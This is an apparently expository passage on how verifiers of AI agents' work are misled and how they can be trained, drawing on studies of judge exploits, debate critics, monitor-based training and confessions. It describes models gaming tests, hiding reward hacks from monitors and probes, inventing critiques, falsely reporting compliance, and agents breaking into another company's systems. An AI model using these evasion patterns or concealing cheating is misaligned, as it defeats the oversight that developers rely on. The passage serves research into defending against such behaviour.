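|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.130 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.143 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.191 |
| Very large | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.210 |

With a penalty of 1 and an acceptance threshold of 0.5, the verifier would accept work that the agent itself describes as a failure. If the penalty is very large, the verifier does no better than it would without a report.

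The penalty does no harm when independent evidence settles the question, because the right estimate is then the same whatever the agent wrote. Developers could therefore apply it only in such cases. They could also restrict it to pairs of reports that make the same factual claim in different words, such as "the fix works" and "the fix works flawlessly". Even then, a small penalty would be safer than a large one, because an agent's more cautious wording may be a real sign of trouble.

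### Why false reports alone teach distrust

Training a verifier mainly on the cases that fool it makes success reports true less often in the training set than in the agent's ordinary work. Suppose a developer starts with 1,000 ordinary cases from the agent, including 827 success reports, of which 686 (83%) are true. The developer then adds 1,000 pieces of broken work with false success reports. Now only 686 of the 1,827 success reports in the training set (38%) are true.

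A verifier that can't check the work gets the best training score by giving each of these reports a 0.38 probability of being true. In use, 83% of the agent's success reports would be true. With a threshold of 0.5, the verifier would reject all work submitted with a success report, including 686 correct pieces in every 1,000 cases. It would still get a perfect score on a test made up entirely of false reports.

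Attaching the same reports to 1,000 pieces of correct work raises the share of success reports that are true to 1,686 of 2,827, or 60%, which is still well below 83%. Matched cases make reports look less informative than they are because the developer, not the agent, decided which work each report would accompany.

Matched cases teach the verifier to inspect the work, and ordinary cases teach it how often real reports are true. A developer could train on both and finish with ordinary cases, or weight the cases so that the combined set has realistic proportions of true and false reports. The verifier could also receive each agent's measured false-report rate. Otherwise it would have to learn one average level of trust for agents whose reliability varies widely.

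To test whether such training worked, the developer should keep at least one kind of misleading evidence out of the training set. For example, the verifier could be trained on false summaries and altered tests, then tested on logs that an agent selected from many runs. If training reduced false acceptances on these logs and left false rejections unchanged, it would have improved the verifier's discernment (d′) and not just its strictness (c). Testing only on new examples of familiar tricks would not show whether the verifier had learned to look for evidence or to recognize a few phrases.

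### Training on empty answers

One part of this design, adding misleading answers labeled as wrong, has been tested fairly carefully. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed the problem when a reinforcement learning run collapsed. The model being trained had begun to answer questions with only phrases such as "Thought process:" or "Solution", and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept accepting them even though it had the correct answer to compare them with.

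The researchers tested judges on ten such empty answers, including a blank space, a colon and the word for "solution" in other languages. They used questions from five sets covering math and general reasoning. All ten answers are wrong, so any acceptance is false.

To build a more robust judge, they started from 160,000 answers that Qwen2.5-72B had already graded. They drew 20,000 of these at random, had GPT-4o mini write a new step-by-step answer to each question, and kept only the first sentence. A typical fragment states that "we need to find" certain sets but ends before giving them. They labeled all 20,000 fragments as wrong and made sure that none matched the ten test answers.

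| Judge | Training as a judge | Average false acceptance rate | Highest rate for any answer and question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | None | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | None | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Graded answers and 20,000 fragments | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Graded answers and 20,000 fragments | 0.8% | 5.4% |

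Most of the 7B model's improvement came before the researchers added fragments. Ordinary training as a judge reduced its average rate from 12.6% to 1.1%, although part of this drop may be due to the different prompts the two versions received. The fragments then reduced the rate to 0.1%. Nearly all of that reduction came from one question set, NaturalReasoning, where the average fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. On the other four sets, the judge trained without fragments was already at or near zero.

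The training labels came from Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted two-thirds of the empty answers. The smaller judge was much less prone to this error, probably because Qwen2.5-72B had graded real attempts, and its grades for those were mostly sound. A flawed model can be a good enough teacher for ordinary cases, but tricky ones need labels from another source. Here the researchers could label the tricky cases with near certainty, since a fragment without an answer can't be right.

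The extra negatives didn't make the 7B judge noticeably worse at ordinary judging. Its agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance agreement), was 0.90 with the fragments and 0.91 without them. Its accuracy fell from 95.0% to 94.5% on a test of answer checking and rose from 82.5% to 84.4% on a harder version. The training mix may explain why the judge didn't learn blanket distrust. Fragments made up only a ninth of the training set, and many complete answers probably began with similar phrases, so the judge couldn't infer the label from the opening words alone.

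Remedies that didn't involve training were less dependable. Having the judge reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the average rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 67% to 51%, but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 13% to 40%. Removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge saw only the response and the correct answer, worked much better on math, where Qwen2.5-72B's rate on a set of grade-school problems fell from 88% to zero. On NaturalReasoning, its rate fell only from 62% to 50%, and a judge often can't assess answers to general questions without seeing the question.

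Zhao and colleagues trained only the verifier, and the gains carried over to empty answers and question sets absent from the added data. But an empty answer is a very simple kind of misleading evidence. It makes no false claim, and the judge could compare it with a correct answer, which a verifier of agents' work rarely has. The researchers also note that they tested only phrases that open an answer. They did not test signs of reflection or self-checking later in an answer, such as "I verified this result", which are much closer to what a coding agent writes in its report.

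### Training with helpful and deceptive provers

Researchers can train a model to keep producing new misleading answers instead of collecting them once. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this with grade-school math problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), which is now mainly of historical interest. They gave a stronger model two roles. It was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced a smaller verifier when acting as a "helpful" prover, and for incorrect solutions that did so when acting as a "sneaky" one.

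The researchers alternated between training the provers and training the verifier, which learned from ground truth to predict whether a solution was correct. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover's solutions became more accurate.

The researchers also asked people to check solutions under time pressure. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. The training that strengthened the verifier also produced a model that was better at misleading humans, so a developer who uses this method has to keep the sneaky prover away from users.

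This game comes close to the matched design because the verifier sees convincing solutions, both correct and incorrect, and learns which are right. But every solution was mathematics that the verifier could read in full, so the results don't show whether such a verifier would notice a missing test run or a log from an earlier version of the code.

### Training models to accept good arguments too

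Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal addressed blanket distrust directly in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024). Their starting point was that a model should keep a right answer when another model argues against it, but give up a wrong answer when the other model is right.

To create training data, the researchers had pairs of models discuss questions and branched the conversations to compare the outcomes of different replies. They then trained the model to prefer accepting the other model's answer when that led to the correct result, and to prefer keeping its own answer when that did.

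Models trained only to resist persuasion did poorly when they needed to accept a correction, and models trained only to accept had the opposite problem. The balanced method largely avoided this trade-off in this study and gave the best overall results on a mixture of both cases. Basta and colleagues later found a similar trade-off with prompts, when a warning made Llama 3.3 70B reject more false corrections but also more valid ones.

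Some gains extended beyond the original kind of conversation. The trained models resisted misinformation better and were less likely to abandon a correct answer when someone merely challenged it. When a stronger and a weaker model worked as a team, their result depended less on which one spoke first.

The models in this study were defending their own answers, so they were not quite verifiers, and they had no work to inspect. The results support training on both good and bad arguments, but they offer little guidance on how a verifier should weigh an argument against a test result. For agent trajectories, the closest example of training is still Advani's word-counting classifiers, which did worse when moved between airline and retail tasks.

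### Giving the judge an opponent

A verifier may also do better if somebody else has a reason to find the missing evidence. In debate training, one model defends a piece of work and another attacks it before a judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this on difficult competition-style math problems. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model judge supplies the reward.)

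The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers never trained. A stronger model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned to play two roles:

1. As the generator, it wrote a solution to the problem.
2. As the critic, it read the solution and argued that it was wrong.
3. The judge read both texts and decided eight times, independently, whether the generator's final answer was correct.
4. The generator's reward was the share of verdicts in its favor, $r$, and the critic's reward was $1 - r$.

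Each player's private reasoning was hidden from the other player and the judge. For debate, the researchers used the true answers only to measure the results. They compared debate with a baseline in which the judge saw only the solution, and with training on rewards from the true answers.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on problems held out of training |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
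| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic raised peak accuracy by only about two points, closing 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on the true answers. It had a larger effect later in training. Without a critic, the generator's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts agreed less and less with the truth. The generator had learned to write comments that imitated the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them when training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

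With a critic, the judge's agreement with the truth and the generator's accuracy both stayed stable for much longer. This helps developers without ground truth, who can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

### Where the critic misleads the judge

The critic is also an interested party, because its reward is higher whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct. Because of this reward, it later rarely did, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions.

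In early experiments without word limits, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time. The researchers then limited it to between 50 and 150 words. They think players in debate training will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They acknowledge that a short limit can keep a critic from explaining a subtle error.

The judge's ability also matters. The researchers weakened the judge by disabling its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and the judge often believed the critic. Letting the generator reply in a third turn made the judge more reliable and the generator more accurate, but the generator also became more aggressive.

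Milgrom and Roberts's theory, described earlier, suggests why. Opposed parties can help a less capable decision maker when their information is verifiable. A standard judge could check whether a step in a proof followed from the one before it, so a critic helped by pointing to the step, but a judge too weak to check the step had to choose between two sets of assertions.

In another test with the weakened judge, the researchers told both players to mislead. The generator learned to ignore the instruction and solved problems about as well as it did without it. The critic kept inventing errors, and the judge performed worse. So an agent can improve while its verifier gets less reliable, and a higher success rate doesn't prove that the verifier is sound.

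Kenton and colleagues also trained the critic with ground-truth labels, keeping the generator's solutions frozen. When they rewarded the critic for classifying solutions itself, it learned to classify them accurately, but when they rewarded it for persuading the frozen judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. Where reliable labels exist, training the verifier directly may therefore be easier than training an adviser for a verifier that can't learn.

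Debate has other drawbacks. The researchers had to reduce the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's to keep training stable, and only half of each batch was used to train the generator's solutions. Preliminary tests with untrained critics did no better than the baseline. In a separate experiment by Wells and colleagues on an easier set of math problems, the critic increasingly exploited the judge with false objections, even though the generator's accuracy rose.

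Debate training changes the agent and its critic but not the verifier. The verifier stayed reliable as the generator's arguments changed, which is a harder test than a fixed set of misleading answers. However, all the arguments were about one type of math problem, and the researchers haven't shown that a critic would help a judge assess test logs or an agent's account of a long run.

### Questioning the agent

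A verifier can also demand details from the agent instead of hearing from an opponent. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc studied this kind of dialogue in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). A prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with claims. The verifier may accept the answer, reject it or challenge the weakest point, and the prover may respond or change its answer. The researchers trained neither model.

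In a stress test, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the correct answers to 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond but told it to defend wrong answers. The verifier was Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that was unaware of this instruction. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers (6.1%). When the researchers also told Sonnet to keep up a convincing defense and mentioned that the verifier was a smaller model, Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

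A verifier that rejected nearly everything would have had rates as low as these, because the test contained no right answers. Ordinary runs, in which the prover tried to answer correctly, are more informative. For these runs, the table shows how often the dialogue ended with the verifier accepting the prover's first answer unchanged. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of very difficult expert questions.

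| Questions | Prover | Verifier | Right first answers accepted | Wrong first answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 101 of 151 (67%) | 7 of 47 (15%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | 83 of 153 (54%) | 2 of 45 (4%) |
| HLE | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 of 96 (25%) | 134 of 417 (32%) |
| HLE | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 158 of 215 (73%) | 110 of 298 (37%) |

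The verifier's acceptance was useful evidence that an answer was right on GPQA Diamond, but not on HLE, where Haiku accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones. Asking an agent for more details probably helps only if the verifier knows enough to assess the reply.

Haiku accepted 15% of Sonnet's honest mistakes on GPQA Diamond, compared with 6% to 9% of its deliberate ones. There were only 47 honest mistakes, so the true rate for them could be anywhere from about 7% to 28%, and the two rates may not differ. A difference would make sense, though, because Sonnet's honest mistakes were on questions it found hard, while in the stress test it had to defend wrong answers to easy questions as well. A training set should therefore include mistakes that agents made naturally as well as lies that developers asked for.

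Acceptance rates can also vary with how researchers run the dialogue. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), an earlier paper on the protocol, reported that Haiku accepted answers unchanged on 77% of the questions, and that 84% of those answers were right. In the later data, Haiku did so on only 55% of the questions, but 94% of those answers were right. Reporting only the accuracy of accepted answers would hide this trade-off.

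### What a passed check can guarantee

Zhang and colleagues also worked out when questioning can protect a verifier against any agent, however persuasive, without training. The verifier must choose its checks so that each has a known chance of exposing a false claim. Let $q$ be the chance that a false claim passes a check that the verifier carries out correctly, and let $e$ be the chance that the verifier does carry it out correctly. If every mistake by the verifier lets the false claim through, the chance that the claim passes $n$ checks is at most

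$$\left[1 - e(1 - q)\right]^n$$

Suppose each check exposes a false claim half the time and the verifier makes a mistake on 1% of checks. A false claim then passes five checks at most 3.3% of the time. A true claim passes all five at least 95% of the time if the agent always supplies what the verifier asks for and any mistake leads to rejection.

The verifier needs many more checks when an error is easy to miss. The researchers give the example of a schedule with 100 requirements, of which perhaps only one is broken. The verifier checks one requirement at random each time and is right 90% of the time. It would need more than 300 passed checks to reduce the chance of accepting a bad schedule to 5%. With a verifier this unreliable, a good schedule might have as little as a 12% chance of passing even 20 checks, since $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$.

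Training could make each check more reliable, but the guarantee comes from the rule the verifier uses to choose the checks. The verifiers in the dialogue experiments chose their own challenges without following such a rule, so the formula doesn't apply to their results.

### When the training material comes from an interested party

Developers may want to train verifiers on transcripts of debates and dialogues. This gives a misleading agent another way to influence the verifier, because its words enter the verifier's training data as well as the evidence the verifier reviews.

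*Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined a subtle version of this risk. In its setup, a dishonest debater defends the correct answer to the question developers are monitoring, but chooses its arguments to mislead the verifier about a related question. For example, it might correctly argue that a piece of code works while misleading the verifier into believing that the code is also secure. The debater can't alter the labels or the training method.

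The researchers trained verifiers of 8 to 20 billion parameters on honest or manipulated transcripts, using 323 pairs of monitored and hidden questions about reading passages and science. Verifiers trained on manipulated transcripts could keep their performance on the monitored questions, and they answered more of the hidden questions correctly than verifiers trained on honest transcripts. But rewording the hidden questions revealed more cases in which training had made the verifier less likely to choose the right answer.

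It is unclear how much practical harm this would do, given the higher overall accuracy. The study's measure divides the drop in the probability of the right hidden answer by the gain on the monitored question, so a small drop can count as serious if training barely improved performance on the monitored question. The study also had the verifiers answer questions rather than review agents' work. Still, the result is a reason to test a trained verifier on matters its training never scored, such as security when the labels covered only whether the code worked.

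Wang and colleagues propose an audit that compares the verifier before and after training on many rewordings of the same question. If the auditor finds no serious loss on 59 independently generated rewordings, they can be 95% confident that at most 5% of all rewordings from the same generator would reveal one. This guarantee covers rewordings like those the generator produces, but an agent trying to get its work accepted may well find others.

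## How the agent's own training changes what its reports are worth

An agent can also learn from its verifier. When the verifier's verdicts supply the reward in reinforcement learning, the agent will more often submit wrong work with the kinds of report that get it accepted. A likelihood ratio that a developer measured before training can therefore be badly out of date by the end.

A simplified form of training, in which the agent learns only from attempts the verifier accepted, shows how fast this can happen. Let $x$ be the share of wrong attempts that come with a detailed explanation. The verifier accepts a share $a_1$ of the wrong attempts that have one and a share $a_0$ of those that don't. After a round of training, the new share $x'$ satisfies

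$$\frac{x'}{1-x'} = \frac{x}{1-x} \times \frac{a_1}{a_0}$$

Suppose an agent includes an explanation with 16% of its right attempts and 5% of its wrong ones, so the likelihood ratio is 3.2 in favor of the work being right. If an explanation doubles the chance that wrong work passes, three rounds of training raise the share of wrong attempts with explanations from 5% to 30%. If the share for right attempts stays at 16%, the likelihood ratio falls to about 0.5, and an explanation becomes a sign of wrong work.

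### What a judge did to a coding model's answers

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) observed something similar in real training. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medium and hard programming puzzles, with a reward of 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. The setup had a known flaw that let the model replace the function that ran the tests. Without a monitor, the model learned to exploit the flaw in all ten training runs, which presented the puzzles in different orders.

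The researchers then added a much larger model, Qwen3 235B, as a judge. It scored each answer for reward hacking, and the model being trained lost 3 points if the score exceeded a threshold. The judge's prompt told it to focus on what the answer did and not to assume that comments and explanations were faithful. In a test before training, the judge caught 67% of hacks and wrongly flagged 3.5% of other answers. Most of the runs with the judge still ended in reward hacking.

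Another model labeled features in the text of the answers. The table compares hacks from runs with and without the judge, and includes ordinary answers from a model trained without the flaw. The ratios, calculated from the published shares, show how much more common each feature is in ordinary answers than in hacks.

| Feature of the answer | Hacks, no judge | Hacks, with judge | Ordinary answers | Ratio, no judge | Ratio, with judge |
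|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation after the code | 5% | 29% | 16% | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Labels on printed test results | 5% | 21% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Comment that the code is broken, incomplete or inefficient | 42% | 6% | 7% | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Remarks about the test function | 37% | 13% | 0.5% | 0.01 | 0.04 |

(Ordinary answers include failed attempts, so these are not quite likelihood ratios for right and wrong work.)

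An explanation after the code went from being a good sign to a bad one. Comments admitting that the code was broken changed just as much. Without the judge, they strongly suggested a hack, but with the judge they were slightly more common in ordinary answers than in hacks. A verifier that had learned to look for them would have lost one of its best clues.

The correlations with the judge's errors were small. The judge missed hacks slightly more often when they had an explanation or labeled test results, but each correlation was about −0.03, which accounts for roughly 0.1% of the variation. The judge caught hacks more often when they contained an admission, and this correlation was the largest, at 0.17. So no single phrase explains why the judge failed, and the loss of admissions may have mattered more than the added explanations.

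Selection by the judge also doesn't explain some of the changes. The share of hacks with an introduction before the code rose from 20% to 37%, even though the judge caught these hacks more often than those without one. Part of the shift in wording may therefore be a general change in style.

### Why random errors did less damage

The researchers also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy suppressed hacking and preserved the model's ability to solve problems at least as well as real monitors of the same or higher accuracy.

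With a 90%-accurate simulated monitor, a hack earns the full 3.5 points but loses 3 of them nine times out of ten. An honest attempt earns 0.5 for compiling, succeeds about 35% of the time and has a 10% chance of a mistaken penalty:

$$\text{hacking: } 3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8$$

$$\text{trying: } 0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25$$

Trying earns more points than hacking, and the model can't change that by rewording its hacks, because the errors here don't depend on the wording. But some wordings fool a real judge more often than others. If one style of hack gets past the judge 90% of the time, that style earns 3.2 points on average, and training pushes the model toward it.

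Real and simulated monitors also differ in the kinds of error they make. The Qwen judge was about 86% accurate before training, but most of its errors were missed hacks. By the same arithmetic, hacking would have earned about 1.5 points and trying about 1.4, so the model had almost no reason to try even before it learned to evade the judge. The calculation doesn't fully explain the results, however, because at 70% accuracy it favors hacking by 1.4 to 0.65, yet the 70% simulated monitors still did no worse than the real ones.

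### Stronger judges and shared weaknesses

A judge's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how reliable it would remain during training. GLM 5.1 scored 85% on the preliminary test, and Qwen3 235B, a less capable model, scored 86%. But the coding model solved 19.4% of test problems honestly after training with GLM 5.1 as judge, compared with 12.7% after training with Qwen. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training, although Wong and colleagues tested only four judges and say more are needed.

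Letting the judge reason before answering improved Qwen's accuracy at the end of training but reduced GLM 5.1's. When it reasoned first, GLM 5.1 seemed more susceptible to comments that justified replacing the tests.

Using a different judge to check the results offers only limited protection, because training can teach the agent to give answers that fool both judges. In the first three runs judged by Qwen, Qwen's accuracy fell by 43%. On the same answers, the accuracy of three other judges that had played no part in the training fell by 30% to 34%. The researchers caution that stronger judges or better prompts might not share the weakness.

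The same problem affects probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. When a model was trained against a probe, it first learned hacks that the probe already missed, and later its activations shifted so that the probe's scores fell. After such training, activations belong with the evidence the agent could have altered, even though they may look like evidence it can't write.

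Training on easier problems cut the share of unmonitored runs that ended in hacking from 100% to 60%, probably because honest attempts earned more reward. For medical advice and short biographies, two other tasks, the researchers combined easier problems with a more capable judge and a lower threshold for penalties. This reduced hacking in the medical task to the level of a model trained without the flaw, and eliminated it in the biographies. A lower threshold makes a judge stricter without making it more discerning, but in training that can be enough for honest work to earn more reward than hacking.

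### Predicting which errors a model will exploit

Developers could strengthen a judge before training if they knew which of its errors a model would find. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, show that predicting this takes more than the judge's error rates, because a model can only learn an exploit that it sometimes produces. Before training, they measure how often the model writes a certain kind of bad answer and how often the judge accepts it, then multiply the two to get what they call "exposure".

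Suppose the model writes 256 answers per training step. One kind of empty answer makes up only 0.3% of them, and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, so it earns about 0.7 rewards per step. Another kind makes up 4%, and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, so it earns about 6. The second kind should spread first, even though the judge rejects it more often.

The researchers tested this with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on math problems. They used 14 kinds of empty answer, including openers such as "Thought process:", which Zhao and colleagues had studied. The model almost never wrote these unprompted, so the researchers mixed them into its earlier training at various rates. The model exploited the judge in 12 of 36 main runs. The answer it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false acceptance rate in only 6.

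All 12 runs used hard problems. On these, an empty answer that the judge accepts is often the only one in its group to earn a reward, so GRPO reinforces it strongly. Overall accuracy was again misleading. One judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three of its hard-problem runs, while the model it was built from, which had 93.3% accuracy, was exploited in only one.

This gives developers who train a verifier on misleading examples a way to choose which exploits to fix first. But fixing one may only delay the problem. When the researchers blocked the winning answer in two runs, another replaced it, and the first exploit appeared only 10 and 20 steps later than before. The method also covers only exploits that someone has already listed, and persuasive accounts of coding tasks are much harder to list and count than empty answers to math problems.

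### When the reasoning goes quiet

An agent's written reasoning can reveal much more than its report, but training can destroy this advantage, as Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2025. Their monitor caught 95% of two kinds of reward hack when it read a coding agent's reasoning, compared with 60% when it saw only actions and outputs (Ghosh, *Truthgate*, 2026). They then penalized a model whenever the monitor caught it. After prolonged training, the model still cheated but no longer revealed its intent (Hochberg, *Fixed or just hidden?*, 2026).

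Google later found the same effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by hacking-related terms, fell by 61%, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

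Anyone who counted only the open discussion would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, open discussion stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in discussion. This was one small run that didn't produce a released model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

The change makes silence about hacking much weaker evidence of honest work. If reasoning about honest work never mentions a hack, the likelihood ratio of silence is 1 divided by the share of hacks that the reasoning doesn't mention.

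| | Silent hacks | Likelihood ratio of silence | Probability that silent work is honest (0.70 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 11.2% | 8.9 | 0.95 |
| End of training | 36.4% | 2.7 | 0.87 |

When training penalizes an agent's reasoning, the agent mentions shortcuts less often, but each mention is just as informative. A verifier therefore needs to know whether the agent was trained this way, because two agents whose reasoning mentions no shortcuts may deserve different levels of trust.

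Google cites this run as an example of why it doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning. Hochberg reports that OpenAI, for a similar reason, doesn't change a sample's reward when its misalignment monitors flag it. The drawback is that training continues to reward the flagged behavior. Even reasoning that isn't penalized may become less revealing. Wong and colleagues cite work by Drori and colleagues in which penalties based only on a model's outputs had this effect.

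### Making an honest report pay

Penalties can favor concealment because they leave the reward for undetected cheating in place. Hochberg works out when this happens in a simple model of an agent facing a task that it can't solve honestly. Suppose successful cheating earns 1 and costs 0.05 in effort, and concealing it costs another 0.05. A monitor catches 80% of open cheating and 40% of concealed cheating, and withholds the reward when it does. The average payoffs are then:

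- open cheating: $1 - 0.80 - 0.05 = 0.15$
- concealed cheating: $1 - 0.40 - 0.10 = 0.50$
- giving up: 0

The penalty has made concealment the agent's best choice. Giving up would be better only if the monitor caught more than 90% of concealed cheating. The developer could instead repair the flaw so that cheating earns no reward, detected or not, or reward the agent with more than 0.50 for correctly reporting that the task is impossible. The developer would need to check some of these reports, or the agent may learn to call difficult tasks impossible too.

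The numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes that training reliably finds the highest-reward behavior. But OpenAI is trying something similar. In July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation in which many of the tasks had appeared impossible to them. The company then began expanding its graders to reward models for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

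The size of the payment matters. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models to say whether a program was correct, which is a verifier's job. A model could answer "correct", which no test can confirm, and always receive a reward $b$. Or it could answer "buggy" with an input that exposes the bug, and receive $r$ if the input worked. If such attempts succeed with probability $p$, honest answers about buggy programs should survive training roughly when

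$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1$$

One code model in the experiments started with a $p$ of about 0.74. With equal rewards, calling every program correct would therefore earn it more reward than looking for bugs. The success rate can rise during training, so some runs slightly below the threshold avoided collapse, as did every run above it.

Rewarding the models too heavily for finding bugs caused the opposite failure. When $pr/b$ was 3, the two code models recognized only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct. Developers who reward a verifier for finding faults, or an agent for admitting them, therefore also need to measure false accusations and false admissions.

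### Training agents to confess

A reward for honesty works better if it is separate from the reward for the task. Suppose an agent has earned 1 point by cheating and would lose it by admitting this. Even with a bonus of 0.3 for honesty, the agent would end up 0.7 better off by staying silent. If the admission doesn't affect the task reward, the agent keeps its 1 point either way and gains 0.3 by confessing.

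Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI used this design in December 2025. After its main answer, the model writes a separate account, called a confession, of whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and its contents don't affect the reward for the main answer. The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 this way and reported that it often confessed to faults it had left out of its main answer, and that training modestly improved the honesty of its confessions.

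Others have trained self-reports in different ways. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned models to admit factual errors they had just made. The models were then more likely to admit hidden objectives when questioned, even when told to conceal them. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how Lee and colleagues trained agents to report their own scheming through a special tool. It also warns that such reports depend on models' ability to describe their internal states, which is still unreliable.

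Rewarding confessions separately from task performance doesn't remove the feedback loop, because a grader, usually another model, still has to judge whether each confession is honest. If the grader misses a violation, the agent is rewarded for denying it, and training can make such denials more common. Cases with known ground truth, such as tasks that no honest solution can pass, would make the grader harder to fool. The agent also keeps its reward for the original cheating, so confession training can reveal misbehavior without reducing it.

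### When a confession, or its absence, should count

How much a verifier can infer from an agent's silence about cheating depends first on whether anyone asked the agent to report on its work. Ghosh gave three Claude models programming tasks whose tests no correct solution could pass, so every pass was a cheat. The models cheated 55 times in the main study, always by writing code that handled the faulty test as a special case. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 committed 52 of these cheats and never mentioned the special case while working. When Ghosh asked the models for a final report, all 55 reports mentioned the special case.

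A verifier could infer almost nothing from the lack of an admission unless the models were asked the question. If they were, a report that mentioned no special case would have been strong evidence of honest work, since the results are consistent with a silent cheating rate of at most about 7%. But the models were asked after the task was over, when they had nothing obvious to lose, and none of the cheats was elaborate. Developers shouldn't expect the same frankness from an agent whose training penalized admissions.

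Other agents are less forthcoming. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined final reports from agents that had broken a rule while pursuing a task. Gemma 4 26B falsely reported that it had complied in 12 of 20 such runs, while Qwen 3.8 27B did so in none of its 10. The six models with the most violations each disclosed them in at most 9 of its 19 or 20 runs, while each of the other six disclosed them in most of its runs.

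An admission may also be partial. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which compares 44 model versions, estimates that agents mentioned a faulty test in about 83% of reports on honest work and 51% of reports on cheating. The likelihood ratio in favor of honest work is thus about 1.6 for a mention and 0.35 for no mention. A verifier should treat "I wrote code to get around the test" as a confession, but not a statement that the test is wrong.

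Agents still can't confess to mistakes they haven't noticed. Suppose a trained agent confesses after 90% of its deliberate violations, none of its unnoticed mistakes and, wrongly, 5% of its correct work. The table shows how this would affect a verifier that starts with a 0.70 probability that the work is right.

| Cause of the wrong work | Wrong work with a confession | Probability right after a confession | Probability right after no confession |
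|---|---|---|---|
| All deliberate violations | 90% | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| Half violations, half unnoticed mistakes | 45% | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| All unnoticed mistakes | 0% | 1.00 | 0.69 |

In the last row, every confession would be a false alarm. That case is extreme, but it shows why a developer has to measure confessions on the agent's ordinary errors as well as on deliberate cheating. A confession is worth checking whatever its likelihood ratio, because the agent usually names a specific fault that the verifier can look for. If the agent confesses that the invoicing program ignores a second discount, one test can show whether it does.

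A verifier that reviews finished work can use confessions freely if its verdicts don't affect the agent's later training. If they do, rejecting work because of a confession restores the penalty for confessing that OpenAI's design removed. Developers could avoid this by withholding confessions from the verifier that sets the task reward and showing them only to the one that accepts or rejects work in deployment.
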